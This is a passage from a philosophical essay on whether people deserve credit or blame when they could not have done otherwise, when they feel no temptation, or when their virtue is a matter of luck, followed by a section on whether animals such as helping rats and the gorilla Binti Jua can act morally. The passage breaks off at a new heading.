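Wolf's later book *Freedom within Reason* (1990) describes a woman who sees a child drowning and jumps in without deliberating. She understands the situation so well, and her commitment is so strong, that she could not have stayed on the shore. Wolf thinks she deserves praise anyway. In their review of the book, *Responsibility, Freedom, and Reason* (1992), Fischer and Ravizza agree about the woman but argue that people can also deserve blame when they could not have done otherwise. They imagine Joe, who pushes a child off a pier for reasons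 of his own. Max has secretly put a device in Joe's brain that would have made him do it if he had wavered. Joe never wavers, so he is to blame, although he could not have avoided pushing the child.

This is a strong objection to Wolf's claim about blame. Fischer and Ravizza allow that a weaker asymmetry might hold only in cases where whatever makes the action inevitable also helps to bring it about. In such cases there may be good people who deserve praise, like the woman on the shore, but no bad people who deserve blame. Both sides accept the claim about praise.

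The woman's case complicates the lesson of Frankfurt's example. Black's readiness to interfere had no effect on what Jones did, but the woman's character both made her jump and ruled out staying on the shore. She still deserves credit, because her grasp of the reasons for going in is what ruled out staying. Fischer and Ravizza describe a contrasting case, in which Maxine uses a brain device to make a woman rescue a child. That woman deserves no praise, because the device made her act regardless of what she thought about the child.

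Wolf's condition helps to tell the two apart. If lifeguards had shouted that they had already reached the child and that another swimmer would get in their way, the first woman could have stayed where she was, whereas Maxine's victim would have jumped anyway. Similarly, "He couldn't hurt a fly" is praise if the man is too kind to do it, but not if he is completely paralysed.

### When the block does the work

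A block on wrongdoing therefore takes away credit for good conduct when the block, rather than the person's own reasons, explains that conduct, but not merely because the block exists. In one hypothetical case, four people each stand to inherit a fortune from an elderly aunt while the God Machine is running.

| Heir | Why the heir does not kill her | Credit for sparing her |
|---|---|---|
| Considers murder and rejects it for her sake | The heir's own reasons | Some, though not murdering an aunt is little to boast of |
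| Is about to decide on murder when the machine intervenes | The machine | None |
| Wants her dead, but knows about the machine and doesn't try | Knowing that it would be useless | None |
| Never thinks of murder | The question never comes up | None, though the heir may be a good person |

All four heirs have clean records. The second may also deserve some blame. If the machine waited until just after the decision, that heir had already chosen murder, like the gunman Georg, whose shot was prevented by a truck. Thersites resembles the third heir if he wanted a throne and knew he could never have one. Gray's Cromwell may have been more like the fourth. He differs from Jones because he did not decide against a massacre, so there was no decision for his poverty to leave intact.

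People often have mixed motives. A cashier may dislike stealing and also know that her employer counts the till every evening. By Frankfurt's narrower principle, people lose responsibility only if they acted *only* because they had no alternative, so she can keep some credit if her dislike of stealing helped keep her honest. One way to test this is to imagine her wearing the ring of Gyges. If she would stay honest while invisible, the evening count was not what kept her honest, but if she would steal, the count was probably at least part of the reason.

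People can also earn credit for setting up the block themselves. Odysseus had his sailors tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. While they sang, only the ropes kept him on board, but he had chosen to be tied up. Similarly, someone who feared his own temper and asked to be connected to the God Machine could take credit for asking, though not for each murder the machine then prevented.

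An unnoticed block can also limit what a person gets credit for. Peter van Inwagen describes a man who sees a crime and decides not to call the police, without knowing that his telephone is dead. Van Inwagen thinks the man is responsible only for failing to try to call, not for failing to call, because he could not have called. Suppose a burglar has a change of heart in front of a safe that, unknown to him, nobody could have opened. He deserves credit for deciding not to steal, but it seems wrong to credit him with saving the owner's money. In Zimmerman's terms, the lock may narrow the scope of the burglar's responsibility without changing its degree.

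The God Machine would make it very hard to apply any of this in practice. Frankfurt admits that it is difficult to know whether Jones acted from fear or for his own reasons, and the machine is designed so that people do not notice when it changes their minds. The first two heirs might both remember considering murder and deciding against it, so neither could tell from memory whether the machine had intervened.

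## The person who feels no temptation

Suppose that Ruth and Tom each find a wallet on an empty street, with £300 and the owner's address inside. Ruth takes it to the address and never wants to keep the money. Tom badly wants to keep it, and he carries the wallet around all afternoon, thinking about what he could buy, before he returns it. Both had the occasion and the power to steal, so neither was prevented by the kind of obstacle that kept Thersites from becoming a tyrant, but Ruth lacked the desire.

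Ruth also differs from the heir who never thinks of murdering his aunt. He has done nothing praiseworthy, whereas she went out of her way to help a stranger and can earn credit for that. The dispute is over whether she earns less credit than Tom because helping was easy for her, and whether she is still the better person.

People are inclined both to call someone who feels no temptation virtuous and to deny it. The philosopher Roderick Long, in *Temptation and Easy Virtue*, points out that we use "fearless" to mean "brave", but also say that nobody can be brave without being afraid. He contrasts a Unity conception of virtue, on which all of a virtuous person's desires favor acting rightly, with an Overcoming conception, on which virtue requires a struggle. Long thinks the Overcoming conception attracts us when we think about who deserves credit, and the Unity conception when we think about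 what we would like to be.

### Aristotle's ranking

Aristotle draws the classic distinction between continent and temperate people in Book 7 of the *Nicomachean Ethics*. A continent (or self-controlled) person has bad desires but doesn't act on them, while a temperate person has no bad desires and would not even enjoy a pleasure that reason forbids. Aristotle means bodily pleasures such as food, drink and sex, but philosophers often apply the distinction more widely. In this wider sense, Tom is continent and Ruth resembles the temperate person.

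Aristotle ranks temperance above continence, which he says in Book 4 is not a virtue but "a mixed sort of state". A continent person reasons well but has the wrong desires, and Aristotle thinks virtue involves feeling rightly as well as acting rightly. This is why he treats people's pleasure and pain as signs of their character in Book 2. Someone who enjoys abstaining is temperate, while someone who resents it is not.

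Continence can still be impressive. In his puzzles about self-control, Aristotle mentions that there is "nothing great" in resisting desires that are bad but weak, so anyone who wants to be admired for continence needs strong bad desires. This makes continence an odd thing to aim at. Nobody would advise Tom to want the money more next time, even though he would then have more to be proud of if he resisted.

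Aristotle says in Book 2 that virtue, like skill, is always concerned with what is harder, and that "even what is good is better when it is harder." This seems to favour Tom, but Aristotle may mean that human beings in general find it hard to have the right feelings about pleasure, and that temperate people have become good at it. Similarly, the better a violinist is, the less she struggles to play a difficult piece well.

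Temptation also matters when people do wrong. Aristotle thinks worse of someone who pursues excessive pleasures with little appetite than of someone driven by a strong one, and asks what the first person would do if their appetite were strong. So if Tom had kept the wallet, his strong desire for the money might have been a partial excuse. It doesn't follow that Ruth's lack of desire reduces her credit for returning it. A weak desire makes a theft worse because it shows how little it took to make the thief steal, but Ruth's lack of desire doesn't show that she would steal so easily.

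Having no bad desires is not enough for temperance, though. In *Book 10*, Aristotle asks which virtuous actions we could attribute to the gods. He says it would be absurd for them to make contracts or return deposits, and tasteless to praise them for temperance, since they have no bad desires. Temperance is a virtue of beings with bodies, whose appetites could have gone wrong. Ruth has bills to pay and enjoys spending money, so it is appropriate to praise her honesty. In the same chapter, Aristotle says that temperate people need resources, because otherwise nobody could tell that they were temperate, and even unjust people pretend to wish to be just. He therefore wants virtuous people to have some opportunity to show their character, but he does not want them to be tempted.

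### The grieving philanthropist

Many readers think Kant ranked Ruth and Tom the other way round. In the *Groundwork*, Kant describes people so sympathetic that they enjoy making others happy, with no vain or selfish motive. He says their kindness deserves "praise and encouragement, but not esteem", because it has no true moral worth. He then imagines one of them suffering a grief so great that other people's troubles no longer move him. If this man tears himself out of his "deadly insensibility" and helps someone anyway, purely from duty, Kant says his action has genuine moral worth for the first time.

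The poet Friedrich Schiller made fun of this. In his verses, a man worries that he isn't virtuous because he enjoys helping his friends, and is advised to despise them and then do his duty with disgust.

Schiller's joke is unfair to Kant. The grieving man has lost the feelings that used to make helping easy, but he doesn't have to fight a desire to hurt anyone. Kant chooses such examples because it is much harder to tell whether people acted from duty when they also had an immediate inclination to do what duty required. As Long puts it, duty requires us to act for the right reasons, but not to know that we are doing so. A struggle can therefore help show that an action has moral worth without giving it that worth.

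Kant complains that the cheerful philanthropist's sympathy leads him to do the right thing only by good fortune. The philosopher Barbara Herman illustrated this with someone who sees a person struggling with a heavy load late at night, at the back door of an art museum. Sympathy alone might lead the passer-by to help a thief. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant's Moral Philosophy*, having a good will is compatible with having all sorts of feelings, and even with cultivating some of them, as long as the person would treat duty as a sufficient reason. So Kant would ask about Ruth's motive, not whether she struggled. He would want to know whether she returned the wallet because it belonged to someone else, or only because she happened to feel warmly towards its owner.

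Kant does define virtue as strength, which again sounds like continence. Baxley's *Virtue, self-mastery, and the autocracy of practical reason* explains the idea using Kant's lectures on ethics. All rational people have autonomy, the power to give themselves the moral law. Virtue also requires what Kant calls autocracy, an acquired power to follow that law when inclinations get in the way. But a person can have this power without constantly fighting their inclinations. When the textbook Kant taught from recommended conquering oneself, he objected that someone who governs himself well has no rebellion to defeat, and that it is far better if "he need gain no victory over himself". He also rejected what he called a killjoy ethic, which would sacrifice every enjoyment.

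Kant contrasts virtue with holiness, a state of mind in which an evil desire never arises. A holy will does what the moral law requires without constraint, so it needs no commands or duties. Human beings always have desires that could conflict with the law, so the best they can achieve is virtue. Like Aristotle in his remark about the gods, Kant thinks that the usual terms of moral praise do not fit a being that could never be tempted. Ruth is not such a being, because although she felt no temptation to keep this wallet, she might be tempted by something else tomorrow.

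### When a sin comes to hand

The rabbis of the Talmud, the collection of Jewish law and debate, asked when people should be rewarded for doing nothing. Yeshivat Har Etzion's *39b*, a lesson on a page of the tractate Kiddushin, discusses two teachings that seem to conflict. One promises good to anyone who performs a single commandment, which implies that people who perform none receive nothing. The other promises a reward to someone who merely "sat and did not sin". Rava, a fourth-century Babylonian rabbi, reconciled them by limiting the second promise to cases in which a sinful matter "came to his hand" and he was saved from it.

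By this ruling, Judge Ames would earn a reward for turning down bribes, and Judge Bell would earn nothing for never having been offered one. The Talmud illustrates the ruling with three rabbis whom powerful women tried to seduce. Rabbi Hanina bar Pappi covered himself in boils, and when the woman cured him, he hid overnight in a bathhouse full of demons. Rabbi Tzadok climbed into a hot oven. Rav Kahana fell from a roof, and the prophet Elijah caught him but complained about having to come so far. Rav Kahana blamed his poverty, which forced him to make a living selling baskets to women, so Elijah gave him a chest of coins so that he could stop. The story honours Rav Kahana for resisting, but nobody in it suggests that he should stay poor to keep being tempted.

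Rava mentions an occasion for sin but does not say whether the person must also want to sin. Yeshivat Har Etzion's lesson assumes that he must. So does the fifteenth-century commentator Obadiah of Bertinoro, whose notes appear with *Mishnayos Makkos Perek 3 Mishnah 15*, a related passage from the older law code on which the Talmud is based. He limits the reward to people who conquer their impulse, as Joseph did in the Bible when his master's wife tried to seduce him.

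The passage itself, however, allows some reward even for people who feel only disgust. One rabbi in it argues that if people earn a reward for not eating blood, which disgusts them, they must earn a far greater one for abstaining from robbery and forbidden sex, which they desire. My Jewish Learning's *Makkot 23* attributes the reward to effort, since sitting still and doing nothing can take all of a person's energy. That explains Tom's reward better than Ruth's, although Ruth would earn one anyway, because returning lost property is itself a commandment.

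Tom's afternoon of wanting the money would probably not count against him. In the discussion translated in Hadran's *Kiddushin 40*, the rabbis say that God treats a good intention as a deed if circumstances prevent the person from carrying it out, but does not do the same with an evil thought that leads to nothing, unless the thought is of idolatry.

### Maimonides's compromise

The twelfth-century philosopher Moses Maimonides saw an apparent contradiction between Aristotle's ranking and the rabbis' sayings. In his *Commentary on the Mishnah*, he reports that the philosophers unanimously prefer the saintly person, who wants to do good, to the person who has to subdue a longing for evil. But the rabbis said that the greater a person is, the greater his evil inclination, and that the reward is in proportion to the labour. They even told people not to say "I do not want to eat meat together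 with milk", but to say that they do want to and that God has forbidden it.

Maimonides argues that the two sides are talking about different kinds of wrong. The philosophers mean things that everyone recognises as evil, such as murder, theft, fraud and ingratitude. A noble soul does not desire these, and anyone who does has a defect. The rabbis mean ceremonial prohibitions, which would not be wrong if the Law had not forbidden them. Wanting to eat meat with milk is not bad, and someone who abstains only because the Law forbids it shows obedience, not just a dislike of the taste. As evidence, Maimonides points out that the rabbis never told anyone to say "I want to kill, but God forbids it."

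Two examples are hard to reconcile with Maimonides's reading of the rabbis. The rabbis told people to say that they wanted a forbidden sexual union, as well as meat with milk. Maimonides has to count the sexual prohibition as ceremonial, but the Talmudic passage from which he takes his distinction lists forbidden sexual relations with murder and robbery, among the laws that people would have needed even if God had not written them down. The passage on blood also promises a greater reward for resisting robbery precisely because people desire it, although Maimonides classes robbery as a universal evil.

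It works better as philosophy, and it doesn't depend on religion. Suppose a judge orders jurors not to read newspaper reports about a trial. A juror who longs to read them has no defect of character, because only the order makes reading them wrong, and she deserves some credit for leaving them alone. Wanting to take a bribe for her vote would be a defect. Maimonides would therefore consider Ruth better than Tom, since stealing is wrong whether or not any law forbids it. But he gives Tom very little credit, and it seems harsh to treat a poor man's longing for £300 as just a flaw in his soul.

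### Poverty and greed

In her essay *Virtues and Vices* (1978), Philippa Foot asked whether a person who wants to run away but doesn't shows more courage than one who doesn't want to. She answered that it depends on where the difficulty comes from. A difficulty that belongs to a person's circumstances provides an occasion for greater virtue, while one that comes from the person's own character shows that the virtue is incomplete.

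Foot's example of theft is close to the wallet case. Poverty makes stealing more tempting, and this kind of difficulty makes honest conduct more virtuous. But being tempted to steal also shows some lack of honesty, because we say of a thoroughly honest person that it "never entered his head". If Tom can't pay his rent and Ruth is rich, returning the wallet was harder for Tom, and he may have shown more virtue than she did. If they are equally well off and Tom is just greedier, his struggle doesn't put him above Ruth. Foot's distinction also fills a gap in Swenson's rule that reliable people earn less praise, since a callous man's indifference to drowning children is a difficulty that he created or that at least comes from his own character.

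Foot applies the same test to Kant's philanthropist. She thinks charity includes caring about other people, so a man who helps them only from duty is good but less charitable than one who also feels for them. However, the man in Kant's example has lost his sympathy through grief, and acting well in such circumstances takes more virtue, so Foot can agree that he does something especially admirable. She would admire Kant's other man, who is cold by temperament, less.

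We can't always sort difficulties this way. Foot notes that someone with claustrophobia may need courage to do what others do without a thought. The fear comes from the person rather than the situation, but we don't normally call it a defect of courage. Likewise, if years of poverty have made Tom greedy, his greed is partly a product of his circumstances, and we can't use Foot's test to decide whether it should count for or against him.

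### Reasons that fall silent

John McDowell's *Are Moral Requirements Hypothetical Imperatives?* (1978) gives a more detailed picture of someone like Ruth. McDowell thinks that when virtuous people see that a situation requires something of them, the considerations on the other side are silenced, which means that they do not count as reasons at all in that situation. On his view, someone who weighs the reasons on each side and finds the moral ones heavier is continent rather than virtuous.

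In his view, a temperate person may like physical pleasure as much as anyone, and may know vividly that she would enjoy a forbidden one, but she isn't tempted because she sees clearly what is required. Similarly, Ruth could know exactly what £300 would buy. If she had won the money in a raffle, that would have been a reason to go shopping, but because the money is in somebody else's wallet, it is no reason to keep it. On this account, she is calm because she understands the situation, whereas something is distorting Tom's view of it.

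This is a good description of many honest people, but silencing seems too strong when doing the right thing requires a real sacrifice. Long discusses a person who has to enter a burning building to rescue someone. He follows Aristotle, who thought that courageous people fear even the dangers they are right to face. Their fear is accurate, because fire really is bad for them and they are risking something valuable for something more valuable. McDowell could reply that a rescuer may value her life without regarding the danger as a reason to stay outside. But the danger is surely still a reason to use the safer staircase, and it is hard to see how it could count in favour of the staircase but not against going in.

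Long adds the philosopher Karen Stohr's example of an officer whose job is to tell families that a soldier has died. The officer ought to feel some reluctance, and something would be wrong with one who whistled on the way to the door. Long concludes that temptation is sometimes valuable because it reflects something true about the situation, not because people earn credit by overcoming it. By contrast, someone who gives up a chance to torture people has lost nothing worth having and should feel no regret. Tom's case falls between these. He is right that the money would be useful to him, so a passing pang would not be a serious fault. His mistake is to be drawn to the money for a whole afternoon as if it might become his.

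### Past struggles and imagined ones

Long has two answers to the complaint that virtue comes too easily to people like Ruth. The first is that they may have worked for that ease, like an athlete who clears hurdles effortlessly after years of training. Aristotle blames people who find it hard to behave well, because their earlier choices made them that way. Long argues that people who find it easy should get credit on the same grounds. If Ruth stole from her mother's purse as a child, felt ashamed and slowly broke the habit, her present ease is partly her own work.

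Long's other answer is that someone who faces little temptation may deserve credit for the greater temptation she would have overcome. In support, he cites the *Magna Moralia*, a work that may not be by Aristotle, which says that a temperate person is also continent in a sense, because he could master bad appetites if he had them.

This is much less convincing, because it has the same problem as Zimmerman's view that the emigrant is to blame for what he would have done in Nazi Germany. If we don't blame people for crimes they never committed, we shouldn't credit them for resisting temptations they never faced. What Ruth would do if she were poor does show how firm her honesty is. If she would keep the wallet as soon as she needed the money, then she returned it largely because she has a comfortable income. But a firm character is a reason to think well of her, not to credit her with struggles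 she never had.

Long distinguishes deserving credit from having a good character. He imagines having an overwhelming urge to kidnap people and torture them to death. He resists it every hour of every day and tries to get rid of it, but never succeeds. Most of us would be horrified to learn this about him, yet it should raise our opinion of him if struggle made people virtuous. Long allows that he may deserve credit for his self-control and that the urge may not be his fault, but denies that this makes him a moral ideal. He adds that most people deserve no credit for being free of such urges, because they never had them.

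The sadist may therefore deserve more credit for his restraint than anyone he meets and still have a worse character than almost all of them. Tom and Ruth are a milder example. Tom deserves more praise for self-control, but Ruth would be the better choice to look after a cash box.

### What children and adults think

In four studies reported in *When the Spirit Is Willing, but the Flesh Is Weak* (2016), Christina Starmans and Paul Bloom asked children and adults to compare two characters who behaved the same way, although only one had conflicting desires. When both characters did the right thing, children aged 3 to 8 thought better of the one who had felt no desire to do wrong, while adults thought better of the one who had overcome that desire.

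When both characters did the wrong thing, children aged 3 to 5 again preferred the one who felt no conflict, while older children and adults preferred the one who had struggled. Aristotle would have sided with the older children and adults, since he thought that people who give in to strong desires against their better judgment are less bad than people who see nothing wrong with what they are doing. The young children therefore seem to be following a simpler rule than Aristotle's. Starmans and Bloom suggest that young children regard inner conflict as bad in itself, and that people learn to value willpower later.

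The adults' preference does not show that Tom is the better person. Readers can tell that a character who is described as struggling cares about doing right, but they may be unsure whether an untroubled character cares or simply hasn't thought about it. People may also be rewarding effort, which is only part of what makes someone good. Long's example of the sadist suggests that the preference has limits, because few adults would admire a man more for wanting to torture people.

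### Gentle by birth

Long's appeal to past struggles does not apply to someone who never had any. Imagine Iris, who was a placid baby and a kind child and has never wanted to hurt anyone. Her brother Hugo had a violent temper and spent years learning to control it. Both are now gentle adults. Hugo can take some credit for that, but Iris seems to have just been lucky.

This is a pure case of constitutive luck. Aristotle thought that people can be born with something like a virtue, and that even children and animals can have these natural virtues. But he compared people who have them without understanding to a strong body that moves without sight and falls heavily. Long likens natural virtue to a partly completed manuscript, and thinks that everyone needs some effort to finish it. Even Iris, who started out mostly kind, probably had to learn when kindness requires her to say something unwelcome.

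Whether she deserves anything for that part depends on whether people can deserve praise or blame for what they did not choose. Robert Adams argues in *Involuntary Sins* (1985) that they can at least deserve blame. Someone may be contemptuous, ungrateful or unjustly angry without having decided to be. Adams thinks such people are to blame for the fault itself and not only for failing to work on it, because that is how they see it when they repent. A man who realises that he has been ungrateful to a friend is sorry for the ingratitude. Adams thinks that even a man who acquired his beliefs in the Hitler Youth deserves reproach for them, because they are part of who he is morally, however he came by them.

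Adams doesn't hold people responsible for every state they are in. Nobody is to blame for a headache, but contempt is different because it is a response to another person and expresses what someone thinks that person is worth. If we accept this, it seems natural to say the same about good responses. Iris may then deserve credit for her gentleness if it comes from noticing when others are in pain and caring about it. If she is gentle only because she has little energy and nothing much excites her, her calm doesn't show how she regards other people, just as a headache wouldn't.

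Hartman could reply that Adams has shown only that involuntary attitudes make people better or worse, not that people deserve praise or blame for them. Adams's point about repentance counts somewhat against this reply, since the ungrateful man does seem to blame himself. But people can blame themselves for things that are not their fault, as Williams's lorry driver might. It is safer to conclude that Iris is admirable than that she deserves credit for it.

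Neil Levy thinks that nobody deserves credit for anything. In *Hard Luck* (2011), he counts a trait as a matter of constitutive luck if it is important to the person, she did not control whether she would have it, and people vary in whether they do. Iris's gentleness qualifies. The usual reply is that people can take responsibility for their traits by working on them later, as Hugo did. Levy answers that this does not remove the luck, because Hugo's decision to work on his temper was also a matter of luck. If the decision came from the patience and good sense he already had, it resulted from his constitutive luck. If those traits did not settle the matter, it depended on what Levy calls present luck, such as his mood that morning or which thoughts happened to occur to him.

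If this argument succeeds, it does not support giving more credit to people who struggle against temptation than to people who feel none. Tom did not choose the strength of will that led him to return the wallet, any more than Ruth chose to be free of greed, so Levy would give neither of them credit.

The compatibilist reply to Nagel also applies to Levy. A woman may be lucky to have learned to read, but if she reads a difficult book carefully and understands it, her understanding is not just more luck. Tom likewise recognised that the wallet belonged to someone else and acted on that. He still made the decision himself, even if a stray thought helped by reminding him of a good reason.

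This reply doesn't remove all the unfairness that worries Levy. Someone born with less self-control than Tom might have kept the wallet after trying just as hard, and it would be wrong to blame that person as though returning it had been equally easy. The sensible response is to blame him less while still giving Tom credit for returning it. Iris earns no credit for withholding blows she never wanted to strike, but she can earn it, as Tom did, when she gives up an evening to sit with a frightened neighbour because the neighbour needs company.

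## The gentle animal

Moss is a family dog who has lived with small children for ten years and never bitten anyone. The family tells visitors that he is a good dog. Like Iris, he was born placid, but he can't learn, as she can, when kindness requires saying something unwelcome. If he bit a child, he probably wouldn't understand why that was wrong. If wrongdoing requires that understanding, a dog that bites everyone has done no more wrong than Moss has.

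Some animals do more than refrain from harm. In 1996 a three-year-old boy fell into the gorilla enclosure at Brookfield Zoo in Illinois. A gorilla called Binti Jua cradled him and kept the other gorillas away until the keepers could reach him. People called her heroic, and the American Legion gave her a medal (*Animal Normativity*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2026). Whether she deserved the medal depends on her motive, and on whether a motive can be moral if the animal who has it cannot think about it.

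### Aristotle on beasts

Aristotle seems to say two different things about whether animals have virtues. In Book 7 of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, he writes that "a brute has no vice or virtue", and that a god has none either, because its state is higher than virtue. But in Book 6, he says that animals have the same natural virtues as children.

The two claims are compatible because Aristotle does not count these natural virtues as strict virtue, which also requires practical wisdom, the ability to see what a situation calls for. He thinks good dispositions are plainly harmful without it. Suppose a devoted dog bites a paramedic bending over its unconscious owner. Nothing is wrong with the dog's devotion, which might have led it to drive off a mugger the week before. But the dog can't tell a paramedic from a mugger, and it might have bitten harder if it were more devoted.

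Aristotle could therefore accept that Moss is gentle but deny that he is virtuous. He could say the same about Binti Jua, however much she cared about the boy, because his objection is about what an animal understands. The objection doesn't explain why animals help each other, which psychologists have studied since the 1950s.

### Hungry monkeys and trapped rats

In 1964 the psychiatrist Jules Masserman and his colleagues trained rhesus monkeys to pull chains for food. They then made one of the chains also give an electric shock to another monkey, in view of the one pulling it. Most of the monkeys accepted some hunger rather than get food this way. One pulled neither chain for 5 days, and another for 12. This looks like concern for the other monkey, but the monkeys may just have found its reaction more unpleasant than hunger.

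In *Helping a cagemate in need*, Ben-Ami Bartal, Decety and Mason (2011) gave rats a chance to help by acting, not just by holding back. They shut one rat in a restrainer, a small container with a door that another rat could push open from outside, and let its cagemate roam the surrounding arena. Each pair had one session a day for 12 days. If the free rat had not opened the door by a set time, the experimenter opened it halfway to keep the free rat from giving up, and did not count that day as a success.

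Rats that learned to open the door took about a week on average. By the end, most of those with a trapped cagemate were opening it within minutes, while few of the others ever opened it regularly:

| What the free rat found | Rats that became regular openers |
|---|---:|
| A trapped cagemate | 23 of 30 |
| An empty restrainer | 2 of 20 |
| A toy rat in the restrainer | 1 of 8 |
| An empty restrainer, with a free cagemate behind a screen | 2 of 12 |

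In another version, nine rats found their cagemate in one restrainer and five chocolate chips in another. They learned to open both about equally quickly, and on average the freed cagemate ate 1.5 of the chips. Rats that had no companion to free ate nearly all five. The free rats may have been generous, or they may just not have guarded their food. *Animal empathy reconsidered* (2026) adapts the experiment into a test case in which a hungry rat frees her companion before going for the chocolate, though the real rats showed no preference for rescue over food.

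### Company or relief

Some psychologists suspected that the free rats only wanted company. Ben-Ami Bartal and her colleagues had tried to rule this out by letting the trapped rat escape only into a separate arena. Nine rats kept opening the door for weeks in this setup, though they eventually stopped if the restrainer was empty. But all nine had learned to open it when doing so brought them company.

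In later experiments, rats opened a door to let a soaked companion out of a pool, but left it shut when the pool was dry, although the companion was just as close. *O Sister, Where Art Thou?*, a review of research on rescue, describes a version in which rats freed a soaked partner even though it came out into a chamber where they could not meet it. But the same review reports that rats that had freed their cagemates from restrainers went on opening the restrainers just as often and as fast when they were empty. Perhaps they had come to like opening doors. However, Blystad, Andersen and Johansen (2019), in *Female rats release a trapped cagemate*, trained rats to open the door before the test and found that they still opened it more often and faster for a cagemate than when the restrainer was empty.

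The desire for company therefore seems unlikely to be the whole explanation. It is harder to tell whose distress the rats want to end. *Anxiolytic Treatment Impairs Helping Behavior in Rats* reports that rats given an anti-anxiety drug did not free their cagemates, although they still opened a restrainer to get chocolate. This is evidence against the desire for company as the motive, unless the drug weakened that desire too. But the drug would also stop a rat that opens the door only to relieve its own anxiety. Ben-Ami Bartal and colleagues conclude only that the rats act to end distress, "either their own or that of the trapped rat".

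These two motives may be more alike than they look. In a story Joel Feinberg retells, Abraham Lincoln stops his coach to save some drowning piglets, then insists he did it for his own peace of mind. Feinberg replies that the piglets could not have disturbed Lincoln's peace of mind if he had not already cared about them. Still, Lincoln wanted the piglets to live, whereas a rat might be just as content with anything that shut out the other rat's distress. A small piece of evidence against this is that rats with a trapped cagemate spent more time in the middle of the arena, near the restrainer, than other rats did. An animal that only wanted to escape something unpleasant would probably have kept its distance.

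### "But should I?"

The Kantian philosopher Christine Korsgaard would not call the rats' behaviour moral even if they cared deeply about each other. *Fellow Creatures* (Korsgaard, 2004) analyses an action into an incentive and a principle. The incentive is something the animal perceives as attractive or threatening, and the principle determines how the animal responds. A cat's principle is to chase small scurrying things, so a moving mouse gives it an incentive to chase. Animals can also learn new principles. A puppy that has met a porcupine will avoid porcupines.

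Korsgaard calls this ability to learn "intelligence" and distinguishes it from rationality. The puppy is aware of the porcupine as something frightening. A rational animal is also aware that she is frightened and inclined to run away, and can therefore ask herself, "But should I?" Korsgaard believes that only human beings can do this, though she accepts that this is an empirical question.

Korsgaard (2010), in *Reflections on the Evolution of Morality*, uses the term "normative self-government" for the capacity to do something because one thinks one ought to. She says it is a feature of the form of moral motivation, not just its content. A chimpanzee that hugs the loser of a fight may want exactly what a kind person wants, but on Korsgaard's view its motive isn't moral, because the chimpanzee cannot consider whether to act on it.

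Korsgaard does not mean this as a dismissal of animals. In *Précis of fellow creatures*, she argues that having a moral nature does not make human beings superior to animals, because it makes no sense to grade animals by a standard that does not apply to them (Korsgaard, 2022). She also thinks we owe animals far more than most people suppose, including not eating them. She would give Moss no moral credit for his ten years with the children, and would not think less of him if he had bitten one.

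### Rowlands's moral subjects

Mark Rowlands agrees that animals are not responsible for what they do, but thinks they can still act for moral reasons. He calls a creature that sometimes does so a "moral subject" and reserves "moral agent" for one that we can also hold responsible.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Rowlands finds the same argument against this in both Kantian and Aristotelian accounts of moral motivation:

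1. A creature that cannot examine its motives has no control over them.
2. If it has no control over them, it makes no sense to say that it should follow or resist them.
3. If it makes no sense to say that, they cannot give it moral reasons.

Rowlands argues against the idea that examining a motive gives a creature control over it. The examination is itself another thought, and we can then ask what gives the creature control over that thought.

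Rowlands's own account begins with Myshkin, a man based on the prince in Dostoyevsky's *The Idiot*. Fitzpatrick explains in *Animal Morality* that Myshkin feels what seems to be compassion when other people suffer, and acts to relieve their suffering, but can't ask whether his feelings are the right ones to have. Rowlands says that we should neither praise nor blame Myshkin, but that his motives are still moral, because suffering is bad, it reliably causes his distress, and the distress moves him to end it. For his motives to be moral, his feelings must be connected to something bad, but he doesn't need to know that they are.

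Susana Monsó extends this to animals that have no idea what others are thinking or feeling. Some researchers hold that the empathy most relevant to morality requires understanding another's emotions. Monsó argues that emotional contagion, the automatic process by which one animal catches another's fear or distress, can be enough. If a rat catches its drowning companion's distress and this makes it want to help, the rat is responding to something bad, even if it does not know that its companion has a mind.

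On Monsó's account, it matters less whose distress the rats wanted to end, because a rat's own distress may be its way of registering its companion's. Emotional contagion without an urge to help would not count, however. An animal overwhelmed by another's panic may just freeze, which doesn't help the other animal.

### Testing a motive that its owner cannot assess

Defenders of this view point out that we praise people who leap to someone's rescue without thinking. Wolf's woman on the shore seems to be an example, but she could have stayed where she was if lifeguards had given her a reason to. Her case shows that people can act morally without reflecting at the time, but not that a creature unable to reflect could do so.

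Rowlands's argument about control has a similar limit. He is right that a second thought does not guarantee control, since people often know they are angry and shout anyway. But it may be necessary for some kinds of control. Someone who notices her anger can leave the room before speaking, and she could hardly plan to do that if she didn't know she was angry. This is a good reason to connect reflection with responsibility, and Rowlands can accept it.

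Another worry is that a motive counts as moral too easily if it only has to be reliably connected to something bad. Ants rescue trapped relatives. Suppose a chemical signal triggers the digging and the ant feels nothing. The ant may respond to its relative's trouble as reliably as Myshkin responds to suffering, but few people would call it compassionate. Rowlands can exclude this ant because he is talking about emotions. The feeling must then matter as well as the connection, most plausibly because through it the animal cares about what happens to the other.

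A real feeling can still prompt the wrong act. Myshkin might help Herman's art thief with his heavy load, and a rat would presumably free a cagemate that a vet had isolated because of an infection. This makes Myshkin less dependable than someone who can stop and ask what the thief is carrying. But it doesn't show that he lacked a kind motive, since sensible people also sometimes help the wrong person, and we call their kindness misplaced.

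So Rowlands seems to be right that a motive can be good even if its owner cannot assess it, provided that "good" describes what the motive is directed at. His claim that the rat has a moral *reason* is harder to defend. Korsgaard can agree that the rat responds to its companion's distress but deny that it treats the distress as a reason in her sense.

### How much depends on the word "moral"

Korsgaard and Rowlands may have little left to disagree about. Fitzpatrick observes that people on different sides of the debate about animal morality disagree relatively little about what animals do, or even about which mental capacities they have. Marc Bekoff and Jessica Pierce, who believe that many social animals have a morality, accept that animals probably lack Korsgaard's self-government. They regard self-government as an outer layer of a Russian doll whose inner layers we share with other species.

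Fitzpatrick thinks some of these writers are talking past each other because they have different aims. Some want to analyse the ordinary concept of morality and test the analysis against people's intuitions. Others want to discover whether morality is a natural kind, a category that exists in nature whatever anyone thinks about it. He argues that the dispute over this second question is largely about terminology, and that researchers should instead ask whether a species has some more tightly defined psychological mechanism.

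He also warns against confusing two senses of "moral". A neo-Nazi has a morality in the descriptive sense, because he has attitudes, terrible ones, about moral issues. Similarly, evidence that chimpanzees have a moral psychology would not show that they are good.

Fitzpatrick's diagnosis fits the rats well. Suppose we knew that a rat was troubled by its companion's distress, acted to end that distress, and could not ask whether it should. Deciding whether to call the rat moral would tell us little more about it. Whether the rat deserves credit is less a matter of wording, because people who think an animal deserves praise or blame have a reason to treat it differently.

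### Duane and Lola

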